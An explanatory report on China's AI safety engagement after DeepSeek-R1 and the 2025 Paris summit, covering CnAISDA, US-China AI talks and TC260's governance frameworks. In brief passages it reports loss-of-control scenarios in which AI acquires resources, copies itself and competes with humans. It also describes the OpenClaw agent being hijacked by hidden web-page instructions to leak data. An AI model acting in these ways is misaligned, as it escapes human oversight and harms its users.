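# China's AI safety engagement after DeepSeek and the 2025 Paris summit

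## What changed in January and February 2025?

Frontier AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. It focuses mainly on two dangers. One is catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The other is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Since late 2023, several governments have founded AI safety institutes (AISIs) to study, test or coordinate work on the risks of advanced AI.

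By the end of 2024, prominent Chinese scientists, some officials and most of the country's leading AI companies had signed at least one statement of concern about AI. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American systems. On 11 February, the American vice president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Analysts have disagreed since then about whether Chinese attention to severe AI risks continued or gave way to the push for growth.

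### One word for safety and security

Some of that disagreement comes from translation. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses "safety" for the harm an AI system may do through accident or misuse, and "security" for attacks on the system itself, such as the theft of a model's trained parameters. Where the context does not show which is meant, Concordia AI translates the word as "safety/security".

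In policy texts, *anquan* also covers content security, which means keeping AI outputs within China's political and legal limits on speech. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that these focus mainly on politically sensitive content. A company can therefore pass one without anyone checking whether its model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. But a reader who takes every *anquan* to mean censorship will miss the passages where Chinese officials do mean loss of control. Readers can only tell which meaning is intended by looking at the risks named in each text.

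### The momentum at the end of 2024

Singer and colleagues found from interviews and Chinese-language documents that worry about catastrophic risk had circulated among Chinese technical experts since at least the late 2010s. It became visible abroad in 2023. That May, leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October, several of China's best-known AI scientists joined Western colleagues in Oxford to call for coordinated global action on AI safety. One of the most outspoken was Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He gave similar warnings in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that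 if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

Research also grew. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. The count is fairly generous because it includes work on watermarking and deepfake detection, but it also covers tests of whether models seek power or assist with chemical weapons.

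Governments became involved in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and invited China despite some opposition. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, together with some dangerous specialised systems. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named both misuse and problems of control. China signed the declaration, and its delegate, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, stressed that AI must remain under human control. Two months later, at Davos, Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross.

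In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a government dialogue on AI. The United States sent some of its most technical people to discuss safety, but China sent mainly foreign-affairs officials with other priorities. The talks stalled, according to a 2025 paper on the history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

The most authoritative Chinese statement of the period came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Communist Party's leaders set economic and social policy for the next five years. In its decision, the party called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The word translated as "safety", *anquan*, is especially ambiguous here. The party placed the phrase among public-safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of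 international relations. But a senior official from Jiangsu province, writing about the same goal in the *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the controllability of general-purpose large models. Some observers concluded that China would soon create an AISI, but it had not done so by the end of the year.

The standards committee TC260 released a safety governance framework in September 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies endorsed voluntary safety commitments that December. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment judged that progress in these years was slow and came largely from the scientific community. Few of the people driving it had regulatory power.

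### DeepSeek-R1 and its reception in China

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in steps before answering. It is also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. DeepSeek was a small, little-known company linked to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Its success shook financial markets worldwide. It also overturned the assumption, which had shaped Chinese policy since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, that China was behind and had to loosen its rules to catch up.

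China's leaders quickly embraced DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met with Li Qiang and with President Xi Jinping, who was urging rapid diffusion of AI and self-sufficiency in the underlying technology. Local governments and state-owned enterprises hurried to install DeepSeek's models. Doctors consulted them on treatment plans, hotel groups used them for customer service, and officials used them in searches for missing people. This was in line with AI+, the central government's campaign to spread AI through the economy, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as more of a rallying cry than a policy with assigned duties. Provincial officials also had their own reasons to take part, since a visible AI project attracts investment and demonstrates competence to superiors.

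Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups still fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and many of the local governments buying AI projects were already deep in debt. This combination of technological confidence and economic weakness was new. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese AI policy had previously moved in cycles, with strength encouraging the party to tighten control and weakness encouraging it to loosen. In early 2025, technological confidence favored tighter control while economic weakness favored looser control.

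The state did tighten its control over DeepSeek. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. These measures count as *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, but they protect a valuable technology from foreigners and don't address the risks it poses to the public.

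### The Paris summit and the American turn

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in the series that had begun at Bletchley, and the change of name from "safety" to "action" was deliberate. President Emmanuel Macron wanted a summit about innovation and investment, and he announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, whereas Bletchley had admitted about 100 people. Laura Caroli writes in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that discussion of losing control of AI moved to the side events. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

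JD Vance, the American vice president, went much further than his hosts. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he told the delegates, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He added that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the company. He also warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology, plainly referring to China.

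China meanwhile sent a much more senior representative to Paris than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and one of the 24 members of the party's Politburo, attended as Xi's special representative. His speech was less substantial than his rank might suggest. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that Zhang offered to "promote development, safeguard security", recalled the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had launched in October 2023, and invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai. On the sidelines, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the AISIs.

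China then signed the summit's closing statement, along with about sixty other countries and international blocs, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The statement does not support the reading that China stood up for AI safety while the United States abandoned it. In the full text, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories praise the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there and promise to keep working on risks to "information integrity". They do not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The United Kingdom complained that the text was not clear enough on global governance and did not adequately address harder national security questions, which is close to saying that it was too weak. Neither country objected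 to strong safety language. China's signature shows that Beijing wanted to take part in these forums, but it is little evidence of its position on frontier risk.

US AI policy had begun to shift before the Paris summit. Within hours of taking office in January, President Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that underpinned his predecessor's AI policy, and the founding director of the US AISI resigned soon afterwards. Days after the summit, the United Kingdom renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AISI would become a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

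The renamed American centre still tested models. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The United States thus kept much of its technical work on misuse but dropped the language of safety and gave up its leading role in safety diplomacy. The Paris speech probably influenced Chinese officials deciding how much AI safety still mattered more than the centre's continued testing did.

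### Two opposite expectations

In February 2025, there was a reasonable case that China's AI safety work would soon decline. The most obvious reason was competitive pressure. A country that has just caught up with its rival may see more to lose from each month of safety testing than one that is still years behind. A summit participant who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs reports that Chinese attendees came home from Paris expecting fiercer competition for computing power, talent and money. Some also expected the safety debate to cool, with scientists needing firmer evidence that existential risks were imminent before policymakers would listen.

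R1's success was also a source of national pride, and officials who had tied their careers to deploying it had little reason to look for its dangers. Companies, too, had more to lose by standing out. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese developers had enjoyed wide latitude over their frontier safety policies but might now hesitate to depart from norms the party seemed to favour.

China also no longer had an American example to follow. The idea of a Chinese AISI took hold because Britain and the United States had created theirs, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. If the other participants were losing interest in safety, China's wish to join them might produce very little safety work.

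R1 could also make Beijing take catastrophic risk more seriously. While the most capable models were all American, such risk was, for Beijing, largely something foreign companies might cause with products most Chinese citizens could not use. After R1, a dangerous capability could appear first in a Chinese laboratory, inside the country's own internet. Singer and colleagues argue that leaders would find such domestic risks harder to ignore, and that a serious accident could quickly shift their attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. This argument holds only to the extent that senior leaders believe catastrophe is possible, and in early 2025 nobody outside the leadership could be sure they did.

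The American withdrawal also gave China a chance to present itself as the responsible power without giving up much, and to court governments that Vance had just lectured. The Chinese attendees whom *Geopolitechs* describes were shocked by the open split between Washington and Europe, but most doubted that China and the EU could overcome their ideological differences. Some feared that China, if still shut out, would build a rival system of standards.

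These arguments can be tested because they predict different things. A diplomatic vacancy gives China a motive to send envoys and found associations, which it can do without anyone in Beijing or Hangzhou examining a model. Fear of home-grown accidents should show up in regulation and in laboratories. Race pressure should have the most effect where caution delays a product. Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether Chinese officials and institutions continued to engage other countries on severe AI risks, whether domestic rules came to address catastrophic misuse and loss of control as distinct from content security, and whether Chinese developers changed how they test and release their models. A change by developers would be the most significant of the three because it would require the most sacrifice.

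Evidence from before R1's release cannot show that the momentum survived it, so dates matter as much as content. The seventeen companies made their commitments on 24 December 2024, although the Carnegie Endowment lists the commitments among the signs of the period that began with R1. CnAISDA appeared in public in February 2025, but a Chinese scientist had named a very similar network on a slide at the United Nations the previous September. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, gave a much-quoted warning at Davos on 21 January, one day after R1's release. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a probable but neglected threat, and said that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He had very likely settled on this message before China's leaders had taken in what DeepSeek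 had done.

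## What is CnAISDA, and did China's safety diplomacy continue?

CnAISDA, which launched alongside the Paris summit, is a network of eight existing Chinese institutions. Its main job is to represent China in talks with foreign AISIs. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of an international network of AISIs in San Francisco. Some Chinese experts joined individual sessions, but China was not among the network's ten founding members. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published five days before CnAISDA's launch event, suggests that this was at least partly because China had no AISI. It also raises the possibility that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners.

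### Members and leading figures

Three of the eight members are academic: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three more are research organisations: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The remaining two come under the industry ministry. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is an influential think tank that also tests AI systems. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI and mostly supports industry associations, so its membership surprised Singer and colleagues. They suggest it may handle administration or represent industry's interests in a group full of people who worry about safety.

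Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA has a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and three of the four people most closely associated with it are based there.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. She has been CnAISDA's main public champion, though her name does not appear on its website. In the *South China Morning Post*, she presented it as China's equivalent of an AISI and defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu granted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. Her argument suits China, which has many of the world's leading open-source developers.

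Andrew Yao gives the network scientific standing and convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have jointly warned of existential risk. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council (China's cabinet), is the main policy thinker. In 2021, he chaired the advisory committee that issued ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the UN Security Council in 2023 and warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The UN slide that named a similar network in September 2024 was his. All four had taken up the issue of controlling AI before China had any diplomatic use for an AISI, which is good evidence that their concern is sincere.

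Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is not a member of CnAISDA. In 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become the national institute. The government avoided choosing among them by building a network out of established institutions.

The network's legal relationship to the government is vague. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by Singer and colleagues, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, publicly confirmed this support. The confirmation does not establish which ministry, if any, directs the network's work.

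Its name also differs between languages. The Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English version puts safety first and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the different order may be a way to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. They suggest "association" may help avoid confusion with the international network of AISIs. I would not read much into the Chinese word order alone, since balancing development with *anquan* (safety or security) is one of Xi Jinping's standard themes.

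The British government set up its institute as a new organisation with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests advanced models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, does its own research and deals with foreign counterparts. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Several of its members test models, but they already did so before they joined. The nearest foreign equivalents are Canada's and France's institutes, which are also coalitions. Unlike many of the newer institutes, CnAISDA explicitly addresses catastrophic risk. Neither France nor India mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes.

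### What CnAISDA proposed in Paris

At its launch, CnAISDA distributed a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese.

1. **A global framework.** The United Nations would be the central forum for consultation, while AISIs would discuss common risks and share good practice. The international community should know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or running.
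2. **Misuse.** Countries should cooperate against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. **Severe risks.** Scientists and governments should agree on what the main dangers are and where the red lines lie. They should also set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. Countries should spend more on safety research.
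4. **Transparency.** Research institutions, companies and governments should share information on standards, regulation and technical work.
5. **Technical safeguards.** Governments should support international research networks, expert panels to identify and assess risks, and the exchange of safety tools.
6. **Capacity-building.** Countries that lead in AI should help others with infrastructure, testing platforms and policy advice.

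The third point goes well beyond the summit's closing statement, which never mentioned catastrophic harm. The first is also stronger than it looks, because stopping a dangerous model from running would require some authority over whoever operates it.

However, the English and Chinese versions of the third point differ. In Chinese, the signatories call for giving early warning (预警) of systems that may pose such risks, without mentioning thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or risk defined in advance, so anyone can check whether a model has crossed it, whereas a warning can be a matter of judgment after the fact. The English text therefore sounds closer to the safety frameworks that Western developers had promised to write, and the Chinese text is less demanding. Neither version includes a number, a deadline or a promise by CnAISDA to test anything itself.

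### From Paris to Shanghai

Chinese officials kept warning foreign audiences about severe AI risks after the Paris summit. In March 2025, two months after Ding Xuexiang's "gray rhino" speech at Davos, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, said that developing AI could mean "opening Pandora's box" and urged the two countries to cooperate on governance. The Politburo's study session on AI that April gave such warnings some weight within China.

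Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July as an early test of how seriously top leaders would discuss frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were mixed. CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels with foreign experts, including "The Global Governance of AI Development and Safety". Speakers discussed how countries might technically verify an AI agreement and what risks could arise when many AI agents interact. AI Frontiers notes that many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time. Companies also renewed their safety pledges under CnAISDA's name.

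In his main announcements, Premier Li Qiang launched the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which emphasises international collaboration and help for countries with less AI capacity, and backed the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. He later announced an initiative at a meeting in New York to spread AI through other countries' economies. AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety came second to development in China's foreign policy, as it did at home. This seems right to me, because an organisation that distributes technology and training can build goodwill towards Beijing even if it never discusses loss of control over AI.

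Xi appeared at WAIC in July 2026, which gave the event a higher political rank than the year before, when the premier had led it. But Zhang Guoqing's thin speech in Paris had already shown that high rank doesn't indicate how much attention safety receives.

According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA still lacked dedicated staff, a budget and a Chinese-language website in the autumn of 2025, and it was not set up to do significant research or testing. It is unclear whether that changed during 2026. CnAISDA does not seem to have become the channel for China's most important AI diplomacy, which moved to senior trade officials.

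### The US-China channel

For more than a year after Paris, the obstacles came mostly from the US government. In March 2025, it put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with listed bodies or transferring technology to them. The government generally justifies such listings by citing ties to foreign militaries. The rules do not forbid non-commercial contact, but their limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, so a cautious American researcher might well avoid a CnAISDA meeting. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in engagement.

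That changed when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the visit, Xie Feng had suggested a broader agenda, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and for checking the brakes before setting off. Ding had used a similar image at Davos sixteen months earlier.

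Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names the leads as Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Neither is a safety specialist, but both are senior enough to make commitments. The format was very different from the 2024 Geneva talks, which the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the Geneva talks partly as a way to stabilise the relationship, much as it had climate dialogues.

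Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Official texts followed almost immediately. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold another round in November and establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

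The two governments described the deal in different terms. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council still wrote "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The difference in wording is minor, but the two sides will have to agree on much harder definitions if the channel is to work.

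Chinese negotiators apparently understood this. A person involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that November would be for specifics. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account set out three areas for progress. First, it said the governments needed to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. Second, they needed rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Third, China should have a full part in the discussion, and more countries should be heard. The first two proposals are unusually concrete for Chinese official media and clearly concern frontier AI safety rather than censorship, but they were agenda items that neither government had accepted as rules.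 On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November, Bessent said the upcoming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account mentions no separate round of talks and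 no exchange on testing. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

Bessent did claim one result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the agreement on human control over nuclear weapons that followed the 2024 talks. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim, but Xinhua did not report a military agreement, so for now the claim rests on the American account.

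### Why does Beijing take part?

Singer and colleagues see a group of sincere experts whose government supports them mainly because it wants a place in global discussions. If that is right, China is likely to send envoys, hold conferences and sign declarations readily, but to be slow to fund an institution or accept limits on its own companies. CnAISDA's first year fits this well, but the events of 2026 fit less neatly. Beijing kept asking for talks when Washington had little interest in them, even though a place in global discussions is worth less without the United States. It later agreed to an incident channel that could oblige it to disclose an embarrassing failure in a Chinese laboratory. Prestige may still explain much of this, since no other dialogue would bring China as much prestige as a bilateral one with the United States.

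The experts may also have had some influence. In May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, dismissed a sweeping cooperation framework as unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents. Concordia AI's newsletter summarised her views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Four months later, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Neither she nor CnAISDA necessarily caused this, since American officials had also wanted one.

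Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. If he is right, China will probably use safety talks to pursue other goals, especially access to advanced chips, and avoid binding commitments. The 2024 talks support his view, since China's delegates wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The 2026 dialogue is part of trade negotiations, which gives China an obvious opportunity to press for this again.

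Yet the evidence from 2026 does not show China making safety talks conditional on chips. Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and included overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI risks. Bessent also said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy with licences. These low orders weaken the idea that China would cooperate only in exchange for chips, although Beijing may still want better ones. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any "chips for safety" bargain but notes that China has begun to invest more in safety. The real test of McGuire's argument will be whether officials use the channel when something goes wrong in a Chinese laboratory.

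Chinese scholars in turn accuse Washington of mixing safety with containment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting, evaluation methods and loss of control. But she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. On 12 November, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) more bluntly accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

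This view correctly predicts that the US would impose restrictions while offering to talk. Washington listed BAAI, a founding member of the body that China had created for such discussions. Bessent described the lead of US laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But American policy was not containment throughout. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* points out that Washington had eased some controls, including those on the H200. Export controls also cannot explain why CnAISDA began without staff or money. Beijing could easily afford the British institute's annual budget of about $68 million, and American policy does not prevent it from hiring people to test Chinese models.

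## Did China's domestic rules begin to address severe AI risks?

Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese officials and technical experts wrote about catastrophic misuse and loss of control in increasing detail, but almost entirely in nonbinding guidance. The binding rules still deal mainly with content security and everyday harms to users.

### What the law requires before release

The main binding rule is the generative AI regulation that took effect on 15 August 2023 (DigiChina, *Forum*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, first wanted companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard. Scholars and companies objected, and the CAC softened the text, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Companies must still assess a generative AI service and register it before offering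 it to the public. They registered 238 services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, set out how to test models for compliance with the regulation. Its 2024 requirements list 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 risks concerns weapons misuse or loss of control. Human testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions and must find at least 90 per cent of its answers acceptable. CAC teams have also run their own audits, concentrating on politically sensitive questions. China's first national standards on AI security, issued in 2025, also focused on current harms, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

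The test also comes late in a model's development. Chinese law regulates companies that provide AI services but exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. A group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, explained this in *Science* in 2025, according to AI Safety in China. A laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model, or release its weights openly, without triggering the pre-release test. The group wanted "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because criminals might misuse open ones.

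### Signals from the leadership in early 2025

On 25 February 2025, the government replaced its 2005 National Emergency Response Plan. The new version lists AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. Concordia AI reported that Xi Jinping placed AI under public security, with natural disasters and food and drug safety, and called for prevention before harm occurs. The plan guides government agencies, and a study session signals the leaders' priorities to officials, but neither requires developers to test anything. It is also unclear which AI risks the leaders had in mind, because *anquan* (safety or security) covers so many.

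In March, the annual Government Work Report promoted AI+, large models and AI-driven robots without mentioning AI safety. The omission has limited significance because the report is mostly about the economy. Other documents from the same legislative meeting were slightly more encouraging. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, wrote for the first time about integrating safety and ethics into AI research and use. The legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, which suggested that a general AI law was still far off.

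The Politburo returned to the subject in April with a session on AI itself. Xi warned that the technology could bring unprecedented risks and challenges, and called for applying emergency management to it. The session gave officials a clear reason to work on severe risks but left them to decide how much of that work should become law.

### What changed in Framework 2.0

On 15 September 2025, TC260 released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It had already described loss of control in the first version, a year earlier, writing that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, TC260 added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected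 the principle to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The first version had also mentioned that AI might help malicious actors obtain nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that the second version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse much more fully. There, TC260 explained that extremists could get such knowledge through models that retrieve documents while answering, and it advised developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. To address loss of control, it recommended that humans make the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

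These remedies are weaker than the descriptions of the risks. A circuit breaker can stop a system its operators are watching, but it does little against one that has already copied itself elsewhere, which is the scenario TC260 describes. The committee also warned that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones. Its only remedy, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying, was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

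Sheehan and Singer think the document was written mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 published an official English translation and presented the first version as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which could suggest a foreign one. TC260 released the document during China's own cybersecurity week, and at the United Nations the following week Chinese diplomats promoted a different initiative, on spreading AI through national economies. The first version had also led to domestic work, and within four months TC260 had drafted a plan of 24 current and future standards, including some on loss of control.

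The framework is not binding, but Chinese authorities can turn guidance into enforceable standards quickly, and so far this speed has benefited content rules most. In March 2025, regulators adopted rules requiring service providers to label AI-generated content, and the rules and supporting standards took effect that September. The planned guide to safety guardrails, which TC260 had proposed as a defence against loss of control, moved more slowly. Early in 2025, Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was drafting it.

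### From emergency planning to the Cybersecurity Law

A week after Framework 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. They divide incidents into content security, data security and cyberattacks, and grade them by the importance of the affected service, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest grade includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should monitor their models, prepare response teams, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines briefly mention models that share hacking techniques but do not cover other dangerous misuse or loss of control.

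TC260's guidelines are a limited response to the scenarios it had described a week earlier. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (James Zhang et al., 2025) considers events that would cause at least billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. A company facing such an event would know from the guidelines whom to call, but would find little advice on a model that was acquiring resources and copying itself.

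On 28 October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since 2017, adding an article on AI to a chapter on what the state will support and promote. Under the article, the state will fund research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, but AI developers gained no new obligations.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published the clearest official ranking of these risks on 24 November. Its 58-page report assessed each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low governance priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher, at medium. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. The report did not cover chemical, biological or nuclear misuse,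 which AI Safety in China called surprising because CAICT's own president had publicly stressed those risks.

Economic growth took priority throughout the year. Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing still gave AI's opportunities more weight than its risks in both rhetoric and practice, with AI+ as the centrepiece.

### Agents and a new working group

In early 2026, many people in China installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Cybersecurity authorities warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users, and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social platform Xiaohongshu. Until then, loss of control over AI had been a subject for specialists. OpenClaw exposed the public to a mild version of it, in which an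 agent misunderstood its users or obeyed someone else.

On 20 March, TC260 created an AI Safety Working Group. A unit that also handled subjects such as quantum computing had previously done most of the AI safety work. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which belongs to CnAISDA. His four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency centre, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China.

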